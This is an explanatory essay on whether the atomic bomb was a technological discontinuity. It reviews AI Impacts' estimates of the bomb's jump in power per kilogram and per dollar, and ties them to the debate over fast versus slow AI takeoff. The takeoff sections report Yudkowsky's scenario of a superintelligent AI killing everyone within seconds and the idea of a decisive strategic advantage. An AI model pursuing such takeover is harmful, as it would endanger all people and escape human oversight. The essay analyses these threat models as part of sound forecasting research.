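# Was the atomic bomb a technological discontinuity, and what does it imply for sudden jumps in AI?

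## Fission, TNT equivalence and the dispute over AI takeoff

In 1940 no chemical explosive was twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The atomic bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 weighed about 4.6 tons and released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, more than four thousand times its own weight. No one had built an explosive of intermediate strength before it.

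For this reason people often cite the bomb as a technology that arrived in one leap, and it now comes up in arguments about how suddenly AI will advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will go abruptly from modest usefulness to overwhelming power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, is the best-known defender of the view that a succession of weaker systems will transform the world first. The measurements of the bomb come from AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence bearing on the future of AI. Its co-founder Katja Grace wrote the summary of its work on sudden technological progress. The group's *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the bomb increased explosive power per kilogram by about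 as much as seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

### Chemical and nuclear energy

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging atoms. When TNT detonates, its carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen atoms recombine into molecules with stronger bonds, mostly hot gases, and the difference in energy comes out as heat and pressure. The reaction involves only the atoms' outer electrons and leaves their nuclei unchanged.

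A nuclear explosive releases energy by changing atomic nuclei, which are held together by much stronger forces than molecules are. The Physics Classroom's *Nuclear Bombardment Reactions* compares uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, with methane, the main component of natural gas. Splitting one mole of uranium-235 (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) yields roughly 1.9 × 10¹³ joules, about 21 million times the 8.9 × 10⁵ joules from burning one mole of methane. The ratio per gram is smaller because uranium atoms are heavier than methane molecules, but it still exceeds a million.

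In fission, as the US Department of Energy's *History* describes it, a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, becomes unstable and splits into two lighter nuclei. The products together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass appears as energy. The split also releases two or three neutrons. If one of them strikes another uranium-235 nucleus, that nucleus may split too. A series of fissions linked in this way is called a chain reaction.

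Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 2, one fission leads to two, then four, and after eighty generations the running total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. If k is 0.5, one fission leads on average to half a fission, then a quarter, and the whole series adds up to two. For any k below 1, the total averages 1/(1 − k) for each fission that starts the process, so even at k = 0.99 the reaction dies out after about a hundred fissions. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, which is how a reactor runs. A bomb needs k to be well above 1 before the heat blows the material apart.

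A fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, reaches 1 when two neutrons in every five cause another fission. The rest either enter a nucleus without splitting it or escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material (material whose nuclei split readily on absorbing a neutron) that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. It is about 52 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and about 10 kilograms for one of plutonium-239, an artificial fissile material.

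These figures hold only for the arrangement in question. A shell of ordinary heavy metal around the sphere scatters escaping neutrons back in, and a thick shell of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, lowers the critical mass from 52 kilograms to about 16.5. The critical mass is also inversely proportional to the square of the density, so compressing the sphere to twice its density cuts it to a quarter. The two bombs of 1945 passed the critical point in different ways. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel at another, neither large enough to sustain a chain reaction by itself. In the Nagasaki bomb, a surrounding layer of chemical explosive crushed a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to sustain one.

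### TNT equivalent and the relative effectiveness factor

Engineers compare explosions of such different kinds by their TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. The energy real TNT releases per ton varies somewhat with the size of the charge and how much of the debris burns in the surrounding air, so by convention a ton of TNT equals 4.184 billion joules. The Nagasaki bomb, at about 20 kilotons (20,000 tons), released about 84 trillion joules. According to the Atomic Archive, an online collection on the history of nuclear weapons, one kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT if every atom split.

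An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is its TNT equivalent divided by its own mass. TNT has a factor of 1 by definition, black powder (the old gunpowder) about 0.55, Nobel's dynamite 1.25, and RDX, a military explosive of the Second World War, 1.6. The highest factor AI Impacts could find for any explosive before the bomb was 1.8, for hexanitrobenzene. The factor for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki is well over 4,000.

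The factors for chemical explosives are approximate because, in demolition work, the amount of one explosive needed to replace another depends on the job. An explosive that is twice as good as another at producing a shock wave may be four times as good at cutting a particular metal. An uncertainty of that size could change the ranking of explosives from black powder to hexanitrobenzene, but it would barely affect a comparison between factors of 1.8 and 4,000.

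### From the discovery of fission to the first Soviet bomb

Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the destruction of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own four years after that. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* between them supply most of the dates:

- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, find barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch recognise that the nucleus has split.
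- **April 1939:** Physicists in Paris, and then at Columbia University in New York, find that each fission releases two or three neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction possible.
- **September 1939:** Niels Bohr and John Wheeler publish a theory of fission which shows that, of the forms of uranium, only uranium-235 splits easily.
- **October 1939:** President Roosevelt receives a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, on the military implications of uranium.
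- **March–April 1940:** Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in England, realise that a bomb of pure uranium-235 is possible and write to the British government.
- **February 1941:** Scientists at Berkeley, California, discover plutonium.
- **July 1941:** A British government committee recommends a large bomb project.
- **19 January 1942:** Roosevelt approves production of the bomb.
- **13 August 1942:** The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, from which the Manhattan Project takes its name.
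- **2 December 1942:** Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- **1944:** Production of uranium-235 begins at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.
- **16 July 1945:** Scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory explode a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, the first nuclear test.
- **6 August 1945:** A uranium bomb, Little Boy, destroys Hiroshima.
- **9 August 1945:** A plutonium bomb, Fat Man, destroys Nagasaki.
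- **25 December 1946:** The Soviet Union achieves its first chain reaction, in Moscow, by the Atomic Archive's dating.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

### What counts as a discontinuity

A technology can improve quickly without improving abruptly. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts began collecting historical cases to learn whether AI is likely to make discontinuous progress on its way to human-level ability. The group needed a measure of abruptness that worked for both ships and explosives, so it counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance delivers. It calls an advance that delivers many years' worth a discontinuity.

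AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers pick a metric and collect the best value achieved by each date. They then decide what the trend was before the advance, usually treating it as linear or exponential. They calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new value, and subtract the time that actually passed since the previous record.

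Suppose, for an invented example, that the strongest rope on sale gains 1% in strength every year, and that a manufacturer then brings out one 50% stronger than the best rope of the day before. At 1% a year, compounded, a gain of 50% takes

ln(1.5) / ln(1.01) ≈ 41 years,

and so the new rope is a discontinuity of about 41 years. Had ropes been improving by 5% a year, the same new rope would have been only about eight years ahead of its time. The score therefore depends on how slow progress used to be as much as on the size of the leap, and a field that has been nearly stationary for centuries can produce enormous scores. The subtraction deals with a different case. If the trend had been 1% a year, and strength then stood still for 41 years before rising by 50% in a day, the score would be nil, since the new rope would only have caught up with the old trend.

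AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the advance clearly broke from an established trend, rather than just departing from a line drawn through sparse or erratic data. In a survey of 37 technological trends, Grace (2020) reported ten events that were both large and robust. We can't infer from this how common such events are, because the group looked for technologies that people already suspected of having jumped.

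Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric. A new cotton gin might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what the cleaned cotton costs and how many workers get hurt, but all three need not jump together. Likewise, a bomb's power per kilogram could jump while its power per dollar improves steadily or not at all, or the reverse.

### Fast and slow takeoff

In discussions of AI, "takeoff" means the passage of AI from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Writers have measured its speed in two easily confused ways, one of which is how long it takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this measure in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) includes his definitions.

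The other way is by what happens between modest and overwhelmingly powerful AI, and this is the sense that matters for the comparison with the bomb. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from having modest effects to being overwhelmingly powerful with little in between. In a slow takeoff, also called a continuous takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world first. This may still happen very rapidly. An AI that remade the economy in stages over five years would count as a slow takeoff in this sense, though hardly by Bostrom's definition, which is based on elapsed time.

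The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky were already debating AI takeoff in 2008. Hanson expected AI to spread gradually, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to take between a few hours and a few years. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

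The answer matters in practice. In a slow takeoff, Alexander explains, people would see the transformation coming and could study AI systems slightly below human level before they had to deal with stronger ones. A fast takeoff would give little warning. Whoever built the first powerful system might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals.

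Christiano's essay offered a test to tell the two apart. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Takeoff therefore counts as slow if the economy goes through a stage of growth that is extraordinary by any past standard before it reaches a faster one. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because any year in which output doubles lies within some four-year stretch in which it at least doubles. If the two intervals could overlap, nearly every path would pass the test.

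AI Impacts applied this kind of test to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years although it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It found another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which includes the beginnings of agriculture, but this case is less certain because the records are sparse. It found no cases after 3000 BC, even during the Industrial Revolution.

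Yudkowsky does not think the test describes the takeoff he expects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objected to Christiano's sketch of a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He thought it most likely that growth would stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds, so no economist would ever record the jump. Still, he argued on Christiano's terms that if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, no four-year doubling would come before it.

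## How far the bomb jumped in power per kilogram, and why

AI Impacts' figure of around seven thousand years is based on three relative effectiveness factors. AI Impacts uses 0.5 for gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, in about the year 800, and 1.85 for the best explosive before the bomb, in 1942. The 1.85 is slightly above the usual 1.8 for hexanitrobenzene. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, has a factor of about 4,500.

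### The calculation

The group treated earlier progress as exponential, meaning that the factor grew by the same percentage every year. Between 800 and 1942 it rose 3.7-fold, so the yearly growth rate was

ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 ≈ 0.00115,

or a little over a tenth of one per cent. At that pace explosives double in power about every six hundred years. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 would have taken

ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years.

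Subtracting the three years that actually passed between 1942 and 1945 makes no visible difference.

The inputs are rough, but plausible corrections to them change the estimate little. If gunpowder had a factor of 0.55, the usual figure for black powder in tables of explosives, the earlier trend was slower and the estimate rises to about 7,300 years. A yield of exactly 20,000 tons from a bomb of 4.6 tons gives Fat Man a factor of 4,350, which lowers the estimate by only about thirty years. AI Impacts first published the study in December 2014 and was still updating it in 2020. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* quotes the group's earlier estimate of about 6,000 years, but the difference between 6,000 and 7,000 means little.

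### A large ratio and a flat trend

Weight for weight, Fat Man was about 2,400 times as powerful as the best explosive before it. That ratio does not depend on any assumption about past progress, but the score in years does, and the nearly flat trend in explosives accounts for much of its size:

| Improvement before the bomb | Size of the discontinuity |
|---|---|
| 0.115% a year (gunpowder to 1942) | 6,800 years |
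| 1% a year | 780 years |
| 10% a year | 79 years |
| Doubling every two years | about 20 years |

Computer chips doubled their number of transistors roughly every two years for decades. At that rate, a 2,400-fold leap would have amounted to less than the hundred years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity. Explosives had improved so slowly that a new chemical explosive only 13% stronger than the best of 1942 would have counted as just over a hundred years of progress if it had appeared in 1945, even though hardly anyone outside the munitions industry would have noticed it.

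The exponential assumption actually keeps the figure down. On a linear trend, the factor gains the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. From 0.5 in 800 to 1.85 in 1942, that gain is 1.35 / 1,142, or about 0.0012 a year, and so the bomb's leap comes to

(4,500 − 1.85) / 0.00118 ≈ 3.8 million years.

AI Impacts mentions only that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, would still put the jump at over three thousand years. The linear trend gives 3.8 million years, so for that trend the bound is true but very loose. We learn little about explosives from the larger figure, except that nobody could sensibly have extended a straight line that far. AI Impacts leans towards treating ambiguous trends as exponential, which was the cautious choice here.

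The group also calculates growth from the first and last points of a trend instead of fitting a line through all of them, so adding the many explosives it leaves out between 800 and 1942 would not change the result. But this method hides how uneven progress was. Nitroglycerin, which chemists first made in the 1840s, has a factor of about 1.54. Explosives therefore barely improved on gunpowder for a thousand years, then a few decades of organic chemistry produced most of the improvement, and progress nearly stopped again. A trend that starts with nitroglycerin rises by only 0.19% a year and makes the bomb a discontinuity of about 4,000 years, which is consistent with AI Impacts' remark about leaving out gunpowder.

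Grace (2020) warned in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the whole survey, that much of the data seemed somewhat unreliable, but she expected the broad outlines to hold. This seems right for the bomb. The number of years of earlier progress it equalled is uncertain, but no reasonable extrapolation from the prewar record predicts a 4,500-fold increase anywhere near 1945.

### Weighing the bomb or only its filling

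The study divides Fat Man's yield by the weight of the entire bomb, including the casing, but for gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene it counts only the weight of the explosive. AI Impacts notes this mismatch and thinks it modestly understates the bomb's advantage.

Whether "modestly" is accurate depends on how one corrects the mismatch. One way is to use the weight of the whole bomb on both sides of the comparison. The Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the war, weighed 9.9 tons and exploded with the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT, a factor of 0.66 for the complete weapon. Fat Man's advantage over it is 2.8 times larger than the study's ratio. If whole bombs had improved at the same rate as explosives, the correction would add about 900 years, which is modest.

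The other way is to compare only the explosive material. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, Fat Man contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium. With a yield equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, that plutonium had about 3.2 million times the explosive power of TNT per kilogram, and about 1.7 million times that of the best chemical explosive. On the study's trend, that jump equals about 12,500 years of progress. But this method overstates the bomb's advantage. A charge of TNT needs little more than a detonator, while the plutonium would not have exploded without several tons of equipment around it, so it is fairer to compare whole bombs.

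Total explosive power jumped far less than power per kilogram. The largest explosion people had caused before the atomic bomb was in December 1917, when a ship carrying munitions blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, with the force of about 2,900 tons of TNT. Fat Man was only about seven times as powerful, but a single aircraft could carry it. Delivering the same yield with Grand Slams would have taken about 3,000 of them, and a Lancaster bomber could lift only one at a time.

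### Nothing between chemistry and fission

The size of the jump comes mostly from the energy in a single reaction. Splitting one uranium-235 nucleus releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, twenty million times the roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules released when one molecule of TNT explodes. A TNT molecule happens to have almost the same mass as a uranium-235 atom (227 atomic mass units against 235), so the ratio per kilogram is about the same. The explosion itself releases only about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, because some of the energy from fission comes out later through radioactive decay or escapes with neutrinos.

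A big difference between two sources of energy need not produce a jump if there are others in between. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, looked for intermediate sources in a table of the energy that various materials store per kilogram. Gunpowder stores 3 megajoules, TNT 4.6, wood 16, petrol 44 and compressed hydrogen 142. The next entry, tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, stores 583,529, and uranium stores about 80 million. Tritium, the lowest nuclear entry, therefore stores about four thousand times as much as compressed hydrogen, the highest chemical one, and the table lists nothing between them. Grace tentatively suggested that this gap exists because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions on the strong force, which binds nuclei.

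For explosives the gap is wider than the table suggests. Tritium releases its energy slowly over many years, so its decay cannot power a bomb. The figure for hydrogen leaves out the weight of the oxygen it burns with. An explosive reacts too fast to draw oxygen from the surrounding air, so it must contain its own oxygen or be mixed with it beforehand. One kilogram of hydrogen needs about eight kilograms of oxygen, and counting both, the mixture holds about 16 megajoules per kilogram, only three or four times as much as TNT. Wood ranks above TNT in Grace's table for the same reason, because the table leaves out the weight of the oxygen that wood needs to burn.

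Chemistry since the war supports this. Eighty years of further work have raised the record for chemical explosives from a factor of about 1.8 to a little over 2. Octanitrocubane, among the most powerful chemical explosives ever made, has a listed factor of 2.38. Chemists have calculated a factor above 5 for octaazacubane, but no one has made it.

AI Impacts attributes the discontinuity mainly to the energy gap, rather than to the chain reaction that nuclear explosives depend on. It expects a similar jump in energy storage density if nuclear fuel ever replaces chemical fuel. Grace's earlier post, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), gives a further reason to play down the chain reaction. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium-235 mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. If there had been no critical mass, and engineers had spent the next seven years building ever stronger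 nuclear explosives, starting from the level of TNT, they would still have made as much progress each year as in about a thousand earlier years. The need for a critical mass might have squeezed seven years of improvement into a single day, but it could not account for the other several thousand years of progress. The post also distinguishes the history of the technology from the behaviour of a single pile of uranium going critical, which some writers on AI use as a different analogy.

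The first bomb also released far less energy per kilogram than fission allows. Completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, while Fat Man released 4,500 times as much per kilogram of its total weight. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, that is slightly less than halfway from the best chemical explosive to complete fission. By 1960, according to the same post, the best weapons released about five million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Some of this increase came from lighter bombs and much of it from the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei. Energy per kilogram had grown more than a thousandfold in fifteen years, doubling about every eighteen months.

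At the rate before 1942, that post-war climb would have taken another 6,100 years. Explosive power per kilogram jumped suddenly in 1945 and then grew by almost as large a percentage again over a decade and a half. This combination is common in AI Impacts' data. Grace (2020) counted fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

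### Whether a weak bomb was possible

Even a vastly better source of energy may enter use gradually. In her February 2015 post, Grace gives the example of fast cars. Turbojets can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet car to take the speed record beat its rivals only narrowly, and later ones widened the lead. She suspected that this is common, because people start using a new technology as soon as it works at all, rather than once it works well. The first nuclear weapons could likewise have wasted nearly all of their energy and exploded about as strongly as TNT, with later ones improving gradually.

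Grace thought that physics prevented nuclear weapons from starting out feeble. To be weaker for its weight, a nuclear bomb would have to contain less fissile material, be smaller, or hold its material together less well. Each of these changes lets more neutrons escape, and if too many escape, there is no chain reaction or explosion. She admitted she did not know how much weaker the first bombs could easily have been, but concluded that feeble ones were "basically out". She argued that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and put a little effort into weapons each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

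In the first comment under the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disputes this. Nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. If the chain reaction starts too early, it blows the material apart before much of it has split, and the bomb "fizzles", with a yield below a kiloton. The shock from an early North Korean test was so weak that outside observers could not tell whether it came from a failed nuclear bomb or a tunnel full of ordinary explosive. The Davy Crockett, a small American battlefield weapon of the 1960s, was designed to yield only 10 to 20 tons of TNT.

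Gwern is right about yield, but Grace's argument is about power per kilogram, and most of these examples are much less feeble by that measure. A reply to the comment makes this point about the Davy Crockett. Its warhead weighed 23 kilograms, so even at 10 tons its factor was about 430, more than two hundred times that of the best chemical explosive. It was also a late product of miniaturisation that no one could have built as a first attempt. Even a bomb of Fat Man's weight that fizzled at half a kiloton would have had a factor of about 110. To do no better than TNT, it would have had to release less than a thousandth of Fat Man's actual yield.

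So there was no physical barrier between 1.85 and 4,500. A sufficiently bad bomb could have landed anywhere in that range or below it. The question is whether anyone had a reason to build one. A good answer, from the reply to Gwern, is that a weak bomb might as well not exist if it is as hard to make as a strong one. Gwern had similarly suggested that weak bombs did not come first because a full-strength one was easy enough to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military wanted power.

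### How little of the uranium had to split

We can test this with the Hiroshima bomb, Little Boy, which was inefficient and the weaker of the two bombs the United States used in war. According to Surf Wiki, it contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which about 1.38%, or 880 grams, split. At 17 tons of TNT per gram, that gives a yield of about 15,000 tons, in line with the usual estimate.

Little Boy weighed about 4.4 tons. To match its own weight in TNT, it needed to release only as much energy as 4.4 tons of TNT, which takes

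4.4 / 17 ≈ 0.26 grams of uranium.

Little Boy would have matched its weight in TNT by splitting about a quarter of a gram of uranium, or one part in 250,000 of the uranium on board. It split about 1.4% and released about 3,400 times as much energy as its weight in TNT. Fat Man split about one kilogram of its 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, or roughly 16%, but it too needed only about a quarter of a gram to match its weight in TNT.

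A chain reaction also passes quickly through the range in which a bomb would count as weak. If each fission causes two more, it takes about eighty doublings to get from a single fission to a kilogram of split uranium, and only the last twelve to get from a quarter of a gram to 880 grams. In practice, growth slows as the uranium heats up and expands. But a growing chain reaction normally ends only when it has blown its own material apart, which takes a lot of energy when that material is many kilograms of dense metal.

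The stronger reason not to build a weak bomb is that it would have saved little uranium. A TNT charge can be as small as its maker likes, and half the explosive gives about half the explosion. But a nuclear bomb must contain more than a critical mass whether it releases the energy of ten tons of TNT or ten thousand. A bomb a thousand times weaker than Little Boy could not have been made with a thousandth of the uranium. Builders could have reduced the amount somewhat, but only as far as the critical mass for their arrangement. They also could not have recovered the unsplit uranium, because even a weak explosion scatters it.

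Enriched uranium was the bottleneck. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), uses partly declassified records to reconstruct how much the project had at each date. The plants at Oak Ridge had sent 2.6 kilograms to the Los Alamos laboratory by early October 1944, 26 kilograms by early March 1945 and 64.3 kilograms by 17 July. Little Boy therefore used practically all the enriched uranium delivered, about 80% of it uranium-235. By July deliveries had reached about 340 grams a day. Even if the builders of a weaker bomb could have recovered the 880 grams that Little Boy split, they would have saved less than three days' supply.

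Engineers usually develop a new device by building a small, poor version and learning from it to build a better one. Each full trial of a uranium bomb would have used about as much uranium as a weapon, and Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough for a second bomb like Little Boy until mid-September 1945. Grace's claim that weak bombs were ruled out is too strong as a claim about physics, but close to right about the choice facing the Manhattan Project. The energy gap made a nuclear explosive vastly more powerful than a chemical one, and the critical mass and the shortage of material left no good reason to build a weak one first.

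## What the first bombs cost per ton of TNT

A government at war wants as much destruction as it can afford. An explosive that is thousands of times more powerful per kilogram but also thousands of times more expensive adds little, except where weight matters. AI Impacts therefore looked at explosive power per dollar as well as per kilogram. Some theories of why technology advances smoothly predict smooth progress much more firmly for cost-effectiveness than for power per kilogram.

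### Why cost might improve smoothly

Grace (2015) explains one such theory in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* by imagining a range of possible projects that all get slightly cheaper every year. A project that is a superb bargain this year was already a good one last year, so someone would have done it then. Buyers therefore adopt a technology at about the time it becomes worth its price. It can be far more powerful than what came before only if it is also far more expensive.

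Grace points out that the bomb's history does not fit, though the bomb looks like a perfect example because it was both. A few years before 1945, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible, so nobody was putting off building them until they got cheaper. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant fraction of national income. If the first bombs gave about as much explosive power per dollar as TNT, it was not because buyers had been waiting for nuclear weapons to get as cheap as TNT.

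She finds some support for a simpler explanation. People search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find. Buyers of explosives care more about cost than weight, so cost should improve more steadily.

### AI Impacts' estimates

The price of an early bomb depends on whether one counts the factories. Marginal cost is the cost of building one more bomb once the plants exist. Average cost is the whole programme's cost divided by the bombs it has produced, so it starts very high and falls as production continues. AI Impacts estimated both, in 2014 dollars:

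| Explosive | Calculation | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 / 0.42 | $5,600 |
| TNT | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 | about $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal | $335 million / 20,000 tons | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average | $20 billion / 180,000 tons | $111,000 |
| US plan reported in 2013 | $60 billion / (3,000 × 50,000 tons) | $400 |

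Wartime manufacturers mixed ammonium nitrate, a cheap explosive, with TNT to fill bombs. The division by 0.42 allows for its lower power. The 180,000 tons are the combined yield of the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, at 20,000 tons each. AI Impacts also mentions a higher estimate of $26 billion for the Manhattan Project, which would raise the average cost to about $144,000 a ton.

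On these figures, an early bomb's marginal cost per ton of TNT equivalent was 1.6 times the price of a ton of TNT, and its average cost was more than ten times that price. AI Impacts had no series of earlier prices to draw a trend from, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in years. It found no clear gain per dollar, but it based this finding on these few prices and called the evidence weak.

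### Checking the prices

The figure for the marginal cost of a bomb comes from an anecdote. Before the aircraft took off for Nagasaki, Admiral Purnell asked its pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew how much the bomb cost. Sweeney said "About $25 million," and the admiral told him to get their money's worth. The project's accounts were secret, so Sweeney may not have known the real cost.

The plants' running costs provide a rough check on the $25 million figure. By estimates from early 1946, the two main uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $18 million a month to run, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, about $3.5 million. Wellerstein's reconstruction implies that producing the uranium for a second bomb like Little Boy would have taken about two months, or $36 million in running costs. If Hanford made enough plutonium for just one bomb a month, the plutonium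 in Fat Man cost about $3.5 million. These sums leave out assembling the bombs. Even so, $25 million is probably too low for a uranium bomb and may be several times too high for a plutonium bomb, which is the kind AI Impacts meant to price.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested a far lower price in November 1945. Many people were dividing the project's $2 billion by the two bombs dropped, which gave $1 billion per bomb. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Atomic Weapons*, warned that this was too high by a factor of about a thousand for any serious programme of atomic armament, which would make a bomb cost about $1 million. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), in *Atomic Power and World Order*, interpreted his remark the same way and noted that two fully equipped B-17 bombers cost substantially more than that. But Oppenheimer was describing what continued production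 could achieve with known methods, not the cost of the bombs of August 1945.

AI Impacts dates its price for TNT, 44 cents a pound, to 1920, but its source is a congressional hearing on spending for 1918. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so correcting the date alone would raise the price of TNT to nearly $14,000 a ton in 2014 dollars. A price from the 1940s, when the first atomic bombs were built, would be better. Appalachian Places' account of a wartime explosives factory gives 15 cents a pound around the start of the Second World War. That is $300 a ton, or between $4,000 and $5,000 in 2014 dollars, less than half of AI Impacts' uncorrected figure.

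In the dollars of the time, Fat Man cost $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent if Sweeney was right, about four times the price of TNT. At Oppenheimer's $1 million, it would have cost $50 per ton, a sixth of the price of TNT. AI Impacts' conclusion still holds after these corrections, but only because the uncertainty is so large. Its two prices are nearly equal partly by luck, since both are probably too high.

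Grace's post gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but the correct figure is 20 kilotons, as the study states. Her comparison of the $25 million bomb with $21 million worth of TNT must be based on the correct yield, because $21 million buys 20,000 tons of TNT at the First World War price, adjusted for inflation to 1945. Buying 200,000 tons would have cost $210 million, about eight times the cost of the bomb.

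The two prices for TNT also allow a guess at the missing trend. A fall from 44 cents to 15 over some 22 years is about 5% a year. At that rate a sixfold fall, to Oppenheimer's $50 a ton, would have taken

ln(6) / 0.049 ≈ 37 years.

This would be a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, though far short of a large one. Two prices are a poor basis for a trend, especially when one dates from a wartime shortage. Still, even with a price that favours the bomb, the calculation gives a jump in cost per ton far smaller than thousands of years.

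### The cost of getting explosives to the target

All these prices for conventional explosives cover only the filling, not the bomb casing or, more importantly, the aircraft and crews. Grace acknowledged that planes and crews seemed to cost much more than the bombs they carried, and that the cost of using weapons might therefore have jumped more than the cost of making them.

Oppenheimer gave the US Senate a figure for this in December 1945, in testimony that the bookseller Ptak (2019) has reprinted. He had seen an estimate, which he believed came from Army Ordnance, that delivering explosive to the enemy had cost $10 a pound. He was not sure that it was reliable, but called it "surely not a crazy one". If it was about right, the TNT itself accounted for only 1.5% of the cost of dropping it. The comparison then looks quite different:

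| What the money buys | Dollars of the time per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| TNT, filling only | 300 |
| TNT, delivered to the target | 20,000 |
| Fat Man, at $25 million | 1,250 |
| Fat Man, at $1 million | 50 |
| First nine bombs, with the whole $2 billion programme | 11,100 |

The figures for atomic bombs leave out delivery, but one aircraft could carry a bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. By this measure, even the first nine bombs were cheaper than TNT when the cost of the entire programme is divided among them.

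Comparing bombs by energy overstates the destructiveness of the atomic bomb, though. The distance at which a blast can knock down a given building grows only with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so the area of damage grows with the two-thirds power. One explosion of 20,000 tons flattens about a twenty-seventh of the area that 20,000 separate one-ton explosions could flatten if none of them overlapped. Most of its energy goes into the centre, which a much smaller explosion would destroy. Incendiary bombs have a further advantage because the city supplies most of the fuel for the fire.

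In July 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the air war's effects, estimated that 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, more than half of that tonnage incendiary, would have caused the same damage and casualties as the Hiroshima bomb. For Nagasaki, where hills sheltered much of the city, 125 B-29s with 1,200 tons would have been enough. A ton of ordinary bombs would therefore have done as much harm as about seven tons of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, or about seventeen tons of the Nagasaki bomb's.

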